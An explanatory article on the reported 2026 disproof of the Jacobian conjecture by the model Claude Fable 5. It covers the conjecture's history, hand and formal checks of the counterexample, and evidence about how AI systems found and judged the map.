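# What Claude Fable 5's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture shows about AI in mathematical research

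## The Jacobian conjecture and the July 2026 announcement

The Jacobian conjecture is a statement in algebraic geometry about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if such a rule can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere at once. Mathematicians tried for more than eighty years to prove this. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a short counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Other mathematicians confirmed it within hours and then disagreed about what it meant for their profession. Mathematical research includes finding answers, checking and explaining results, building on them, writing long proofs and choosing questions, and much of the disagreement is over which of these activities the disproof is evidence about.

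### Reversing a map near a point, and everywhere

A polynomial is an expression built from variables and numbers by addition and multiplication, such as 3x² − xy + 5. Its degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, which is 2 here. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list, with each output a polynomial in the inputs. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). If the outputs are u and v, we can recover the inputs as u − v² and v. These formulas are also polynomials, so the map has a polynomial inverse. Every map discussed below has the same number of outputs as inputs, and that number is the dimension.

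Not every map has an inverse. Squaring sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so the output 9 doesn't determine the input. Squaring does have an inverse near 3, because each output near 9 comes from exactly one input near 3, which is its square root. It has no inverse near 0, where its derivative, 2x, vanishes. Rolle's theorem says that if a smooth function of one real variable takes the same value at two points, its derivative is zero somewhere between them. A function whose derivative is never zero therefore never repeats a value. Arno van den Essen's survey *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* (1997) introduces the conjecture as the question of whether polynomial maps in several variables obey a version of this theorem.

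A map in several variables has a table of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian matrix, in place of a single derivative. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. The determinant of this matrix is called the Jacobian determinant. For two outputs f and g, it is (∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x), and its absolute value is the factor by which the map scales the area of a tiny patch around a point. The map flattens the patch if the determinant is zero. By the inverse function theorem, the map has an inverse near any point where the determinant is nonzero.

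For smooth maps in general, passing this local test at every point does not guarantee that different inputs give different outputs. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (e^x cos y, e^x sin y) has partial derivatives e^x cos y, −e^x sin y, e^x sin y and e^x cos y. Its determinant is therefore e^(2x)(cos² y + sin² y) = e^(2x), which is never zero. But adding 2π to y changes neither output, so (0, 0) and (0, 2π) both land on (1, 0). The map wraps the plane repeatedly around the origin, so points a full turn apart land in the same place even though points close together do not. A modified version of this map has a determinant of exactly 1 everywhere and still sends different points to the same output.

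Polynomials, though, are far more rigid than sines and exponentials. Mathematicians usually state the conjecture over the complex numbers, which include square roots of negative numbers. Over the complex numbers, every nonconstant polynomial equals zero somewhere. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a polynomial, so if it is never zero, it must be constant, as Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture is easy to prove in dimension one, because a one-variable polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant has the form ax + b, which has a polynomial inverse.

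A polynomial can be nonzero at every real point without being constant. In the 1990s, Sergey Pinchuk used this fact to build a polynomial map of the real plane, with components of degree 10 and 25, whose Jacobian determinant is never zero but which sends different points to the same place. Because the determinant is not constant, his map refuted a stronger statement but not the Jacobian conjecture itself.

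A Keller map is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is the statement that every Keller map has a polynomial inverse. The converse is easy to prove with the chain rule. If a map has a polynomial inverse, the Jacobian determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, which is possible for two polynomials only if both are constants. Tao describes the conjecture as the assertion that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

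Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht proved in 1962 that if a polynomial map on complex space is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output, then it reaches every point and has a polynomial inverse. Any counterexample to the conjecture must therefore be a Keller map that sends two different inputs to the same output, and one such map is enough to disprove it.

### A conjecture with many false proofs

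Ludwig Kraus, a Czech mathematician who died in his twenties, published the first statement of the conjecture in 1884. He presented the two-variable version as a theorem and gave the first false proof of it. Later mathematicians working on the problem overlooked his paper until Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the Origin of the Jacobian Conjecture*, found it by searching a database of mathematical reviews for an old German term for Jacobian determinants.

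Kraus held one output fixed and followed the input x as the other output varied. If the map sent different points to the same output, x would have several possible values, and those values would have to change places as the output circled certain critical points. A nonzero determinant rules out such points wherever x stays finite, and this part of the argument is sound. For the points where x tends to infinity, Kraus relied on the derivative of an expression of the form 1/s^m at s = 0, where it has no derivative. Rodríguez Díaz observes that controlling what happens at infinity is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches.

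Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question anew in 1939, for polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and for most of a century mathematicians credited him with originating it. Accounts differ on whether he meant only two variables. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh, who worked on the problem at Purdue University, traced the name "Jacobian conjecture" to a seminar there in the late 1960s, when Oscar Zariski pointed out that the assertion was still unproved. In 1998 Stephen Smale made it Problem 16 on his list of eighteen problems for the next century. According to Yang (2026), in *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution*, Vladimir Arnold had asked Smale for the list on behalf of the International Mathematical Union.

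By then the conjecture was known for false proofs by good mathematicians. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both eminent in the field, each claimed proofs that contained subtle errors. Journals published several of the false proofs, according to van den Essen.

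Some of the correct partial results were minor, and others seemed close to a full proof. In 1980, Stuart Wang proved the conjecture in every dimension for maps of degree at most two. The argument takes a few lines. Suppose a Keller map of this kind sends two different points to the same value. Along the straight line between them, the map has degree at most two, so its rate of change at the midpoint equals its average rate over the segment. That average is zero because the map has the same value at both ends. The Jacobian matrix at the midpoint therefore sends a nonzero direction to zero, so its determinant is zero there, which is impossible for a Keller map.

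Degree three, the next case, is in effect the last one. Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright, and separately Yagzhev, proved that if the conjecture held for maps of degree three in every dimension, it would hold for all maps. Their reduction turns a map of high degree in a few variables into a cubic map in many. Checking cubic maps one dimension at a time was slow. Wright settled a special class of them in dimension three in 1993, and Engelbert Hubbers needed what was then a powerful computer to do the same in dimension four the following year.

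### What experts expected

The Jacobian conjecture poorly fits the general definition of a conjecture as something mathematicians believe, because specialists had long distinguished the two-dimensional case from the rest. In two dimensions, there was considerable evidence for it, and Moh's computer-assisted work of 1983 had ruled out counterexamples of degree up to 100. In three or more, the positive results covered maps of special forms and provided little evidence about others. Edward Formanek wrote in 2011 that there was strong evidence for the two-variable conjecture but not for the version in many variables. Van den Essen and Moh had each suggested in the late 1990s that the conjecture might be true in two variables and false in many.

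There were also structural reasons for the distinction. In two dimensions, every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse is a composition of simple maps: linear changes of coordinates, shifts, and maps like the earlier (x + y², y), which add to one coordinate a polynomial in the other. This is not true in three dimensions. Yang notes that Shestakov and Umirbaev proved that one well-known invertible map cannot be decomposed this way. A related problem, the Markus–Yamabe conjecture, had been disproved in every dimension above two by the time of van den Essen's survey.

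Before the July announcement, mathematicians had not agreed that the conjecture was true. A specialist could have expected it to fail in three dimensions and still been astonished that a map of degree seven was enough to disprove it. Polynomial maps that send different points to the same point are easy to write down, and so are Keller maps, but nobody had written down a map that was both. Lee quotes a Math Stack Exchange user who remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate might write down a counterexample.

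### A year of AI results, and a post on X

AI systems had been moving into research mathematics for about a year. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school students' contest whose problems are hard but have known answers. Work on open questions followed quickly, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes some of it. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines computer programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, also at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about whether a standard optimisation method always converges. The model repeatedly produced wrong proofs,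 and Ryu saved the correct fragments and fed them back to it.

Progress sped up in 2026. In February the organisers of a challenge called First Proof set ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and gave entrants a week to solve them. The models solved more than half. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old claim about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size in the plane. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur working with a language model, solved another of Erdős's open problems, number 1196. By June such results had led sixteen mathematicians to publish the Leiden Declaration, which calls for common rules on the use of AI in mathematics.

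Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes it as the public version of Claude Mythos, a system the company had earlier called too capable to release. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago and a friend of Alpöge's, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to him. Alpöge, who also has a position at Harvard, had spent a decade using algorithms on similar problems, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

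The model worked on the conjecture on Sunday 19 July, while Spain and Argentina played the football World Cup final. Alpöge announced the result on X with the words "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". He thanked Mathew for asking about it and "my other close friend fable" for working during the match, and he added the formula for a map in three variables. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the post. Sources date the announcement to either 19 or 20 July because it was still Sunday in the United States but already Monday in Europe. The Next Web reports that Alpöge posted during the match, but the European date suggests he posted somewhat later.

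The formula was 216 characters long. It defines a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and which sends three different points to the same point. The same example refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case, which Kraus thought he had proved, is still open.

Mathematicians accepted the counterexample in less than a day. Van den Essen recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that a former student emailed him the formula within hours, and that he passed it on to other former students the same day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that when he woke on Monday, somebody had already checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. A second verification, in a different program called Isabelle,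 is dated 20 July and appears in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). By Tuesday the post had more than 20 million views.

According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Alexis Gallagher gave an infinite family of further counterexamples on 20 July, and David Speyer gave a geometric explanation of the example on 23 July.

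Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called the Jacobian conjecture probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had so far played a significant part. People disagreed from the start about what the disproof means for mathematics as a whole. The phrase "very rapid and very unsettling change" in the headline of Roytburg's article for Fortune is a quotation from Mathew, who added that he meant junior mathematicians especially, though many readers will have taken it as the mood of the profession. The rapid-change reading is that the disproof marks a fast and general change in who or what does mathematics, while the narrow reading is that it shows skill at a special kind of task, searching for a short object that is easy to check.

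## Checking the counterexample

Alpöge's map takes three numbers x, y and z as inputs and gives three outputs:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample is a map whose outputs are polynomials of degree 7, 6 and 4. A patient reader can confirm by hand that it is a Keller map and that it sends three different points to the same point.

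### Three points with the same output

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, so f₁ = z = −1/4 and the other two outputs are 0. The map therefore sends this point to (−1/4, 0, 0).

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are:

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

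f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which reverses the signs of x and y. This leaves xy and y² unchanged, so f₁ is again −1/4. Every term of f₂ and f₃ changes sign, so both outputs are still 0. All three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

A little more algebra shows where these three points come from and why there are no others. The third output factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), so it is zero only if x = 0 or x²z = 2 − 3xy. If x = 0, the first two outputs are z + 4y² and y, so y = 0 and z = −1/4. If x is not 0, replacing x²z by 2 − 3xy in xf₂ gives 4xy + 6. Since f₂ must be 0, xy = −3/2. With that value of xy, the same replacement makes x²f₁ equal to −1/4. Since f₁ must also be −1/4, x² = 1, and x is either 1 or −1. Gao proves that a typical output of the map comes from exactly three inputs.

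### The determinant

The determinant is easiest to calculate at the origin. There, f₁ changes only with z, at rate 1; f₂ only with y, at rate 1; and f₃ only with x, at rate 2. The Jacobian matrix therefore has 1, 1 and 2 on the diagonal running from top right to bottom left, and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is minus the product of these three entries, which is −2. Shaska (2026) obtains the constant this way in *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture*.

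The determinant also has to be −2 at every other point. A computer algebra system can check this by keeping x, y and z as symbols and differentiating each output with respect to each variable. It then multiplies out the determinant of the nine derivatives and collects like terms. Every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. This result holds at every point because the calculation never replaces the variables with particular numbers.

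Many people ran this calculation on the first day. John Baez (2026), a mathematical physicist, described it in a post just before 1 p.m. UTC on Monday 20 July and added that "a bunch of us have done it by now". Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* consists mostly of three Mathematica statements that define the map, compare two of the colliding points and compute the determinant.

The calculation by hand is a "tedious but simple calculus exercise", according to *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, a blog post from the same week. A symmetry that Shaska describes makes it much shorter. Multiplying x by a nonzero number t, dividing y by t and dividing z by t² leaves the products xy and x²z unchanged. It also divides f₁ by t², divides f₂ by t and multiplies f₃ by t. The input and output factors cancel in the determinant, so it has the same value at (x, y, z) as at (tx, y/t,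 z/t²). Taking t = 1/x moves any point where x is not 0 to a point where x = 1, so it is enough to check the points with x = 1. By continuity, a polynomial that equals −2 wherever x is nonzero also equals −2 where x is 0.

Set x = 1 and write u for 1 + y. The bottom row of the Jacobian matrix is then 2 − 6y − 3z, −3, −1. Adding a multiple of one column to another doesn't change a determinant, so we can use the last column to turn the bottom row into 0, 0, −1. The determinant is now −1 times that of the two-by-two block in the top left corner. The first column of this block contains

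P = −3u²z − 9u³ + 15u² − 3u − 1

Q = −6uz − 18u² + 30u − 6

and the second column simplifies to −u − P and −2 − Q. The determinant of the block is P(−2 − Q) − (−u − P)Q, which reduces to uQ − 2P. Multiplying out, uQ is −6u²z − 18u³ + 30u² − 6u, and 2P is the same expression with 2 subtracted. The difference is 2, so the full determinant is −2.

### Why trial and error would fail

The map takes minutes to check, but finding it by trying formulas would be hopeless. A polynomial in three variables of degree at most d has (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/6 coefficients. The map's three polynomials have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so someone looking for a map of this shape has 120 + 84 + 35 = 239 coefficients to choose. Differentiating lowers a polynomial's degree by one, and each term of the determinant is a product of three derivatives, one from each polynomial, so the determinant can have degree up to 6 + 5 +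 3 = 14. A polynomial of degree 14 has 680 coefficients, and all of them except the constant must be zero, which gives 679 equations in 239 unknowns.

Alpöge's map has only 16 nonzero coefficients, all whole numbers from −3 to 12. Even someone who knew that range in advance would have 16 possible values for each of the 239 coefficients, which gives about 10²⁸⁸ possible maps.

Tao made a rougher count that allows degree 7 in every output. The determinant could then have degree 18, with 1,329 non-constant coefficients. (One copy of his post says 1,299, but his blog now says 1,329, which matches the binomial formula.) He compared this with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial of degree 7. A map has three such polynomials, so the right number is 360. His conclusion that brute force was very unlikely to find the map holds with either number.

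These counts show that a search needs some idea to narrow it, not that counterexamples are unlikely to exist. Keller maps that have inverses satisfy the same equations, and there are infinitely many of them, such as the maps that add a polynomial in y to x and leave y and z unchanged. The equations overlap in ways that counting unknowns doesn't reveal. Shaska's symmetry would narrow the search very effectively. If we allow only terms that scale in the right way, 20 coefficients are left to choose, and only 23 of the determinant's non-constant coefficients could be nonzero.

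| Maps considered | Coefficients to choose | Determinant coefficients that must vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Degree up to 7 in every output | 360 | 1,329 |
| Degrees up to 7, 6 and 4 | 239 | 679 |
| Degrees up to 7, 6 and 4, with the symmetry | 20 | 23 |

A theorem proved after the announcement is relevant to the point about rarity, though it may not make that point precise. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) shows that for any choice of degrees, the conjecture holds for almost all polynomial maps. The proof uses the terms of highest degree in each output. In almost every map, these vanish together only at the origin, so the map sends distant points to distant points. A Keller map with that property has an inverse. In Alpöge's map the highest terms are x³y³z, 3x³y²z and −x³z, which all vanish whenever x or z is 0, so the theorem doesn't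 apply to it.

But above degree 1, the conjecture holds for the maps this theorem covers only because none of them are Keller maps. By the theorem, any Keller map whose highest terms vanish together only at the origin has an inverse. For every map of this kind, though, the number of inputs that lead to a typical output is the product of the three degrees, so it can have an inverse only if every degree is 1.

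### Finding compared with checking

A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover infinitely many Keller maps, but the disproof needed only one map and the two calculations above. This is why the result could be easy to confirm even though it was so hard to find. Over the following days, mathematicians worked out the geometry that explains why the map works, but the disproof doesn't depend on that explanation.

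The opposite kind of claim, that no object of a certain kind exists, is harder to check. Kirtchakov (2026), an independent researcher who used Fable 5 for his computations, shows in *Certify* that no counterexample of degree 6 or less has the same symmetry as Alpöge's. Trying examples could not establish this. Kirtchakov reduced the problem to eight systems of polynomial equations, the two largest with 18 and 19 unknowns. For each system, a program showed that the equations together imply 1 = 0, so they have no solution. He also confirmed that Alpöge's map satisfies the corresponding equations for degree 7, which guards against a mistake in the setup that would rule out everything. He published the inputs, outputs and scripts, so readers can rerun the programs, but few could follow the algebra by hand.

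### The Lean and Isabelle verifications

A computer algebra system can contain errors, and its user has to trust how it simplifies expressions. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, by contrast, the user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules.

Formal checks appeared almost as quickly as informal ones. Dean Cureton and Alex Harrison each published a Lean verification on the day of the announcement, according to Ramos and colleagues, who cite both in their Isabelle entry. Lenz's *The Jacobian conjecture is false*, a machine-generated fact-check, lists another Lean verification dated 23 July.

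The Isabelle proof starts from the definition of a polynomial as an expression built from constants and variables by addition, multiplication and whole-number powers. Ramos and colleagues define partial derivatives by the usual rules for such expressions, and prove that over the complex numbers these agree with derivatives defined by limits. They then write out all nine partial derivatives of Alpöge's map and prove that the determinant is −2 at every point. They separately prove that the three points are different and that the map sends them to the same output.

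To connect these facts to the conjecture, they define a polynomial inverse as a second polynomial map that undoes the first in either order. Any map with such an inverse must be injective, so Alpöge's map has none. Some versions of the conjecture require the determinant to be exactly 1. Multiplying the first output by −1/2 gives a counterexample to those as well, and the three points then land on (1/8, 0, 0). The argument for the three-variable map works over any number system that contains the fractions and follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic, including the real and complex numbers. Finally, they formalise the step to higher dimensions by proving that the extra coordinates do not affect the determinant.

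The Isabelle entry also discloses that AI helped construct the proof. This does not weaken the proof, since the kernel checks the steps regardless of who or what wrote them. A human reader still has to confirm that the definitions express the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. That is quick here because the definitions of a polynomial, a Keller map and an inverse take up a few lines, but it can be a serious task for longer proofs in more specialised fields.

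Proof assistants can also be wrong. Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel that could have made it accept a proof of a false statement, but only if someone bypassed the ordinary interface and sent the kernel a specially constructed definition. Isabelle is a separate program based on a different logic, so the same error is very unlikely to affect both. The formal proofs mainly add certainty here, because the result is short enough that people had already confirmed it by ordinary algebra.

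### What nobody had to take on trust

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells access to Claude, and no journal or referee had vetted Alpöge's post. Either would be a good reason to wait before accepting many scientific claims. A reader of a drug trial has to trust that the company reported the results for every patient. Here the formula contains all the evidence, and anyone who runs the calculation gets −2, whether or not they trust Anthropic.

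The conjecture's long history of false proofs gives little reason to doubt the counterexample either. In a debate between two AI systems in Lenz's fact-check, the side defending the conjecture cited this history to call for extreme scepticism about machine-generated counterexamples. But the false proofs survived because they were long arguments in which a single bad step, such as Kraus's treatment of points where x tends to infinity, could go unnoticed. The counterexample depends on two finite calculations that people have repeated with different tools.

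Readers can't tell from the formula how Alpöge and the model found it, or how much each contributed. For that, they have to rely on what Alpöge and Anthropic have disclosed.

### Models that rejected the result

Some AI systems continued to deny that a counterexample existed. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, written a couple of days after the announcement, describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before its disproof. Claude replied that no counterexample was known and that the problem was still open, and it asked for a source.

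This is a normal consequence of how language models work. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model can recall only what it learned from text that existed before training ended, and later facts reach it only through the conversation or a tool such as web search. Fable 5 came out almost six weeks before the discovery, so its parameters could not contain the result, and the session that produced the map did not change them. In a new conversation, the same model will treat the conjecture as open unless the user or a search supplies the result.

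Giving a model the formula is a different test, because the model can then do the algebra. Users posted examples in which Claude expressed astonishment as the calculation came out right, and one user reported that Claude had checked the result in seven ways. In an informal experiment, a programmer sent the map, the claimed determinant and the three colliding points to 14 models without web access. Seven confirmed the counterexample, and five gave incorrect arguments that the determinant was not constant. One ran out of space before answering, and one requested more information. The conclusions were similar when the programmer changed the prompt to claim that a cat had typed the formula by walking on the keyboard.

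Missing knowledge can't fully explain the five rejections, since the prompt contained everything needed for the calculation. The models may have made ordinary algebraic mistakes, or training text that described the conjecture as open may have made them more likely to find fault with the counterexample. One prompt per model is too few to tell which explanation is right. The experiment does show that asking a chatbot was a poor way to check this result in July 2026, and a free computer algebra program could compute the determinant exactly.

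## What is known about how the model found it

When Alpöge announced the counterexample, he didn't publish his prompts or the model's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. He also didn't disclose how long the model ran, how many attempts failed or what other software it used. Most of what people have since written about the search is inferred from experiments with other models or from the formula itself.

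### What Alpöge disclosed

Alpöge's post on X establishes little more than that Mathew asked about the conjecture and Fable worked on it. Ramos and colleagues likewise describe Fable's part only as "work leading to the map" in their Isabelle entry. Neither source shows who decided to look for a counterexample instead of a proof, who chose three dimensions, or whether the model produced the formula all at once.

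Alpöge answered some replies to the post. According to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, he mentioned two related conjectures that the result might also affect and said he had announced this one first because it was better known. He did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. Mathew told her that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". His remark hints at a more computational route, since he might have had a story to tell two days later if the model had reached the map through a clear geometric idea. This is only a hint, because he may not have seen the session.

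No fuller account seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Mathematicians who write about the map still cite the announcement, as van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) does in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* and Gao does in the November revision of his paper. Van den Essen wrote in September that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, except that he had used Fable.

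The announcement does not support the confident accounts some writers have given of how the counterexample was found. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news article, says that Mathew asked whether a counterexample could exist and Alpöge gave the task to the model, which did the rest. The blog post *the tool is not the author* says that Alpöge directed the search and the model only let him check more candidates than a person could by hand.

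### A second model reaches the same map

Aaron Lou of OpenAI gave the problem to an internal version of Codex, the company's coding agent, without web search. According to *让张益唐苦熬7年的雅可比猜想，Fable 5竟一夜推翻证伪* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Codex derived essentially the same counterexample from scratch and wrote out its strategy, a proof and a reproducible derivation. The article appeared on 21 July, less than two days after Alpöge's post.

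The Codex derivation starts from factoring a cubic polynomial and ends with a change of coordinates. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the roots can go with the linear factor. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is therefore a three-to-one operation, if we ignore constants that can move between the factors. Tao built his explanation of the counterexample on the same operation.

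Turning off web search kept Codex from looking up the formula, and a model running in those first two days is very unlikely to have trained on it. But Lou already knew that the conjecture failed in three dimensions. Before 19 July, anyone working on the problem had to decide how to divide their effort between proving and disproving it, and between two dimensions and higher ones. A prompt that merely asks for a counterexample in three variables removes both decisions. The article's brief description of the run includes neither the prompt nor the number of attempts, so we can't tell how much of this knowledge Lou passed on.

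Even so, the run makes it less likely that only a specialist's private insight could have led to the map, because a different company's model reached it soon afterwards without having seen it. Van Dobben de Bruyn reports that Andy Jiang also used AI to find a geometric explanation, which he posted one day after the announcement. Explaining the map is easier than finding it, since Jiang already had the formula, but his result suggests that the models available in July could work out the relevant geometry.

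### An experiment with hints

A hobbyist called SonOfLilit tried to measure how much help Fable needs to find the counterexample. SonOfLilit's post on the forum Hacker News, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, describes a loop with two copies of the model. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning trace.) The first copy saw the counterexample and wrote instructions for finding it without giving it away. The second copy tried to follow them in a fresh conversation. If it succeeded, the first copy removed details from the instructions. If it failed, SonOfLilit asked it for a status report, which the first copy used to work out where the attempt had gone wrong and edit the instructions.

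Four hints survived in SonOfLilit's summary:

- Avoid the standard reductions, such as the one to cubic maps, because they turn a simple counterexample into a complicated one.
- Look in three dimensions, not two.
- Look for a map that sends three inputs to a typical output, not two.
- Build the map from two steps whose Jacobian determinants cancel.

The advice against two-to-one maps is sound. SonOfLilit attributes the underlying result to Euler, which is doubtful; in 1973 L. Andrew Campbell proved a theorem that covers it. Complex space has no holes for a map to wrap around, so a two-to-one map onto it would need some outputs where the two inputs merge. A Keller map can't merge inputs, because it has an inverse near each of them. Both inputs would instead have to go to infinity as the output approached such a point, so the map would miss a whole surface of outputs. A polynomial that is zero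 exactly on that surface, applied to the map's outputs, would give a polynomial in the inputs that is never zero and so must be constant. All the outputs would then satisfy a single equation, which is impossible for a map with an inverse near every point. A three-to-one map avoids this problem, since two inputs can go to infinity while the third stays finite.

The choice of dimension also has a basis in the literature. Orevkov (1987), in *On three-sheeted polynomial mappings of C^2*, proved that a three-to-one polynomial map of the complex plane cannot have a constant Jacobian determinant. A three-to-one map in three dimensions was therefore the first case these theorems left open, and a well-read solver could have picked it out without seeing the answer. But the theorems gave no reason to expect that such a map existed.

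The fourth hint is easiest to see in the map itself. Write u for 1 + xy and g for 2 − 3xy − x²z. In Gao's analysis, Alpöge's three outputs become:

f₁ = (u + u² − gu³)/x²

f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x

f₃ = gx

We can calculate the map in two steps. The first replaces (x, y, z) by (x, u, g), and its Jacobian determinant is −x³. The second turns (x, u, g) into the three outputs, and its determinant is 2/x³. By the chain rule, the determinant of the whole map is the product of these two, which is −2.

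Neither step is a Keller map, because the first flattens space where x = 0 and the second divides by x, so it isn't defined there. The combination works only because the divisions leave no remainder. When x = 0, u is 1 and g is 2, so the numerators are 1 + 1 − 2 and 2 + 4 − 6, which are both zero. The numerator of f₁ also contains the second factor of x that it needs. SonOfLilit describes the cancelling determinants as x and c/x, where c is a constant, which is the same idea divided differently between the steps.

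SonOfLilit is not a mathematician and advises readers to take the list "with a grain of salt". The summary is probably too short for Fable to succeed with it consistently, although a longer prompt did work, and SonOfLilit stopped simplifying because it was time to sleep. The copy that wrote the hints also knew the answer, and three of the four hints describe features of it. The experiment therefore gives a rough upper limit on the help Fable needs, but it doesn't show how much help Alpöge gave. Like Lou's run, it shows that a model can follow a route to the map, but not that a model would choose that route unprompted.

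### Did the model start from Vitushkin's example?

The most specific claim about the model's sources comes from a shared chat that j2kun quoted on Hacker News, in which Claude wrote that the seed was "almost certainly Vitushkin's old rational 'counterexample'". This refers to the Russian mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin, and "rational" means that the map's outputs are quotients of polynomials.

The chat is weak evidence for this. Claude was looking at an already public formula and had no access to the session that produced it. In the same chat, it describes the map as something it did and "can't remember doing". It was guessing at a plausible earlier source, as any reader of the literature could. Someone who replied to j2kun pointed out that Alpöge or Mathew could also have put Vitushkin's example in the prompt, and that nobody could know while the original session remained private.

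Vitushkin (1999), in *Evaluation of the Jacobian of a rational transformation of C^2*, studied rational maps of the complex plane. The example in question is probably the one that sends (x, y) to

(x²y⁶ + 2xy², xy³ + 1/y).

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 wherever it is defined, and it sends both (1, 1) and (−3, −1) to (3, 2). If the outputs are a and b, then b² − a = 1/y², so y has two possible values, one the negative of the other. Each determines x, so the map is two-to-one.

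The map is undefined where y = 0 because of the term 1/y. This is a serious defect, because counterexamples are easy to write down once division is allowed. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x², y/(2x)) has determinant 1 and sends (x, y) and (−x, −y) to the same point. The conjecture is hard because it requires polynomials, which are defined everywhere.

Nobody could have repaired Vitushkin's map by clearing the denominator, because no polynomial Keller map in any dimension is two-to-one. A repair has to add a third input for each output, and by Orevkov's theorem it then has to add a third variable too. The two maps share the general idea of balancing a factor in one place against a division in another. They also share a determinant of −2, but this means little, since multiplying one output by a constant can change the determinant to any nonzero value.

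Another of Vitushkin's constructions is arguably closer. Orevkov's *Rudolph diagrams and analytic realization of Vitushkin's covering* describes a three-to-one map onto a four-dimensional ball, which Vitushkin built with the Jacobian conjecture in mind. (A plane with two complex coordinates has four real dimensions.) Two of the three inputs merge along a surface, and removing that surface leaves a space of inputs with the same shape as ordinary four-dimensional space. Van Dobben de Bruyn describes Alpöge's map similarly, as a three-to-one map with the places where inputs merge removed, leaving ordinary three-dimensional complex space. Vitushkin's construction was topological, meaning it concerned shapes that can stretch and bend, and Orevkov's 1987 theorem had already ruled out a polynomial version in the plane.

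So there were precedents for both the cancelling division and the three-to-one covering, and either could have been in the model's training data. Whether the model's work counts as discovery depends on how much of the problem remained, and here most of it did. Specialists had known the rational example for 27 years without turning it into a polynomial one. We would normally credit a mathematician who managed that with disproving the conjecture, and we would expect the paper to cite Vitushkin. The missing citation is a fair complaint about how models present their results, but it doesn't make the map less new.

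No earlier appearance of the polynomial map has been found, which suggests that the model did not recall it from an obscure source. An author who understood what the map did would have had every reason to announce it. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* also records that Claude denied a counterexample existed, but this is weak evidence against recall, since a model might have absorbed a formula without connecting it to the conjecture.

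### A route that needs no AI

Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he wanted to know how a person could have found the map. His derivation uses calculus, some algebra and one theorem from 1955. At each step he makes what he considers the simplest and most likely choice.

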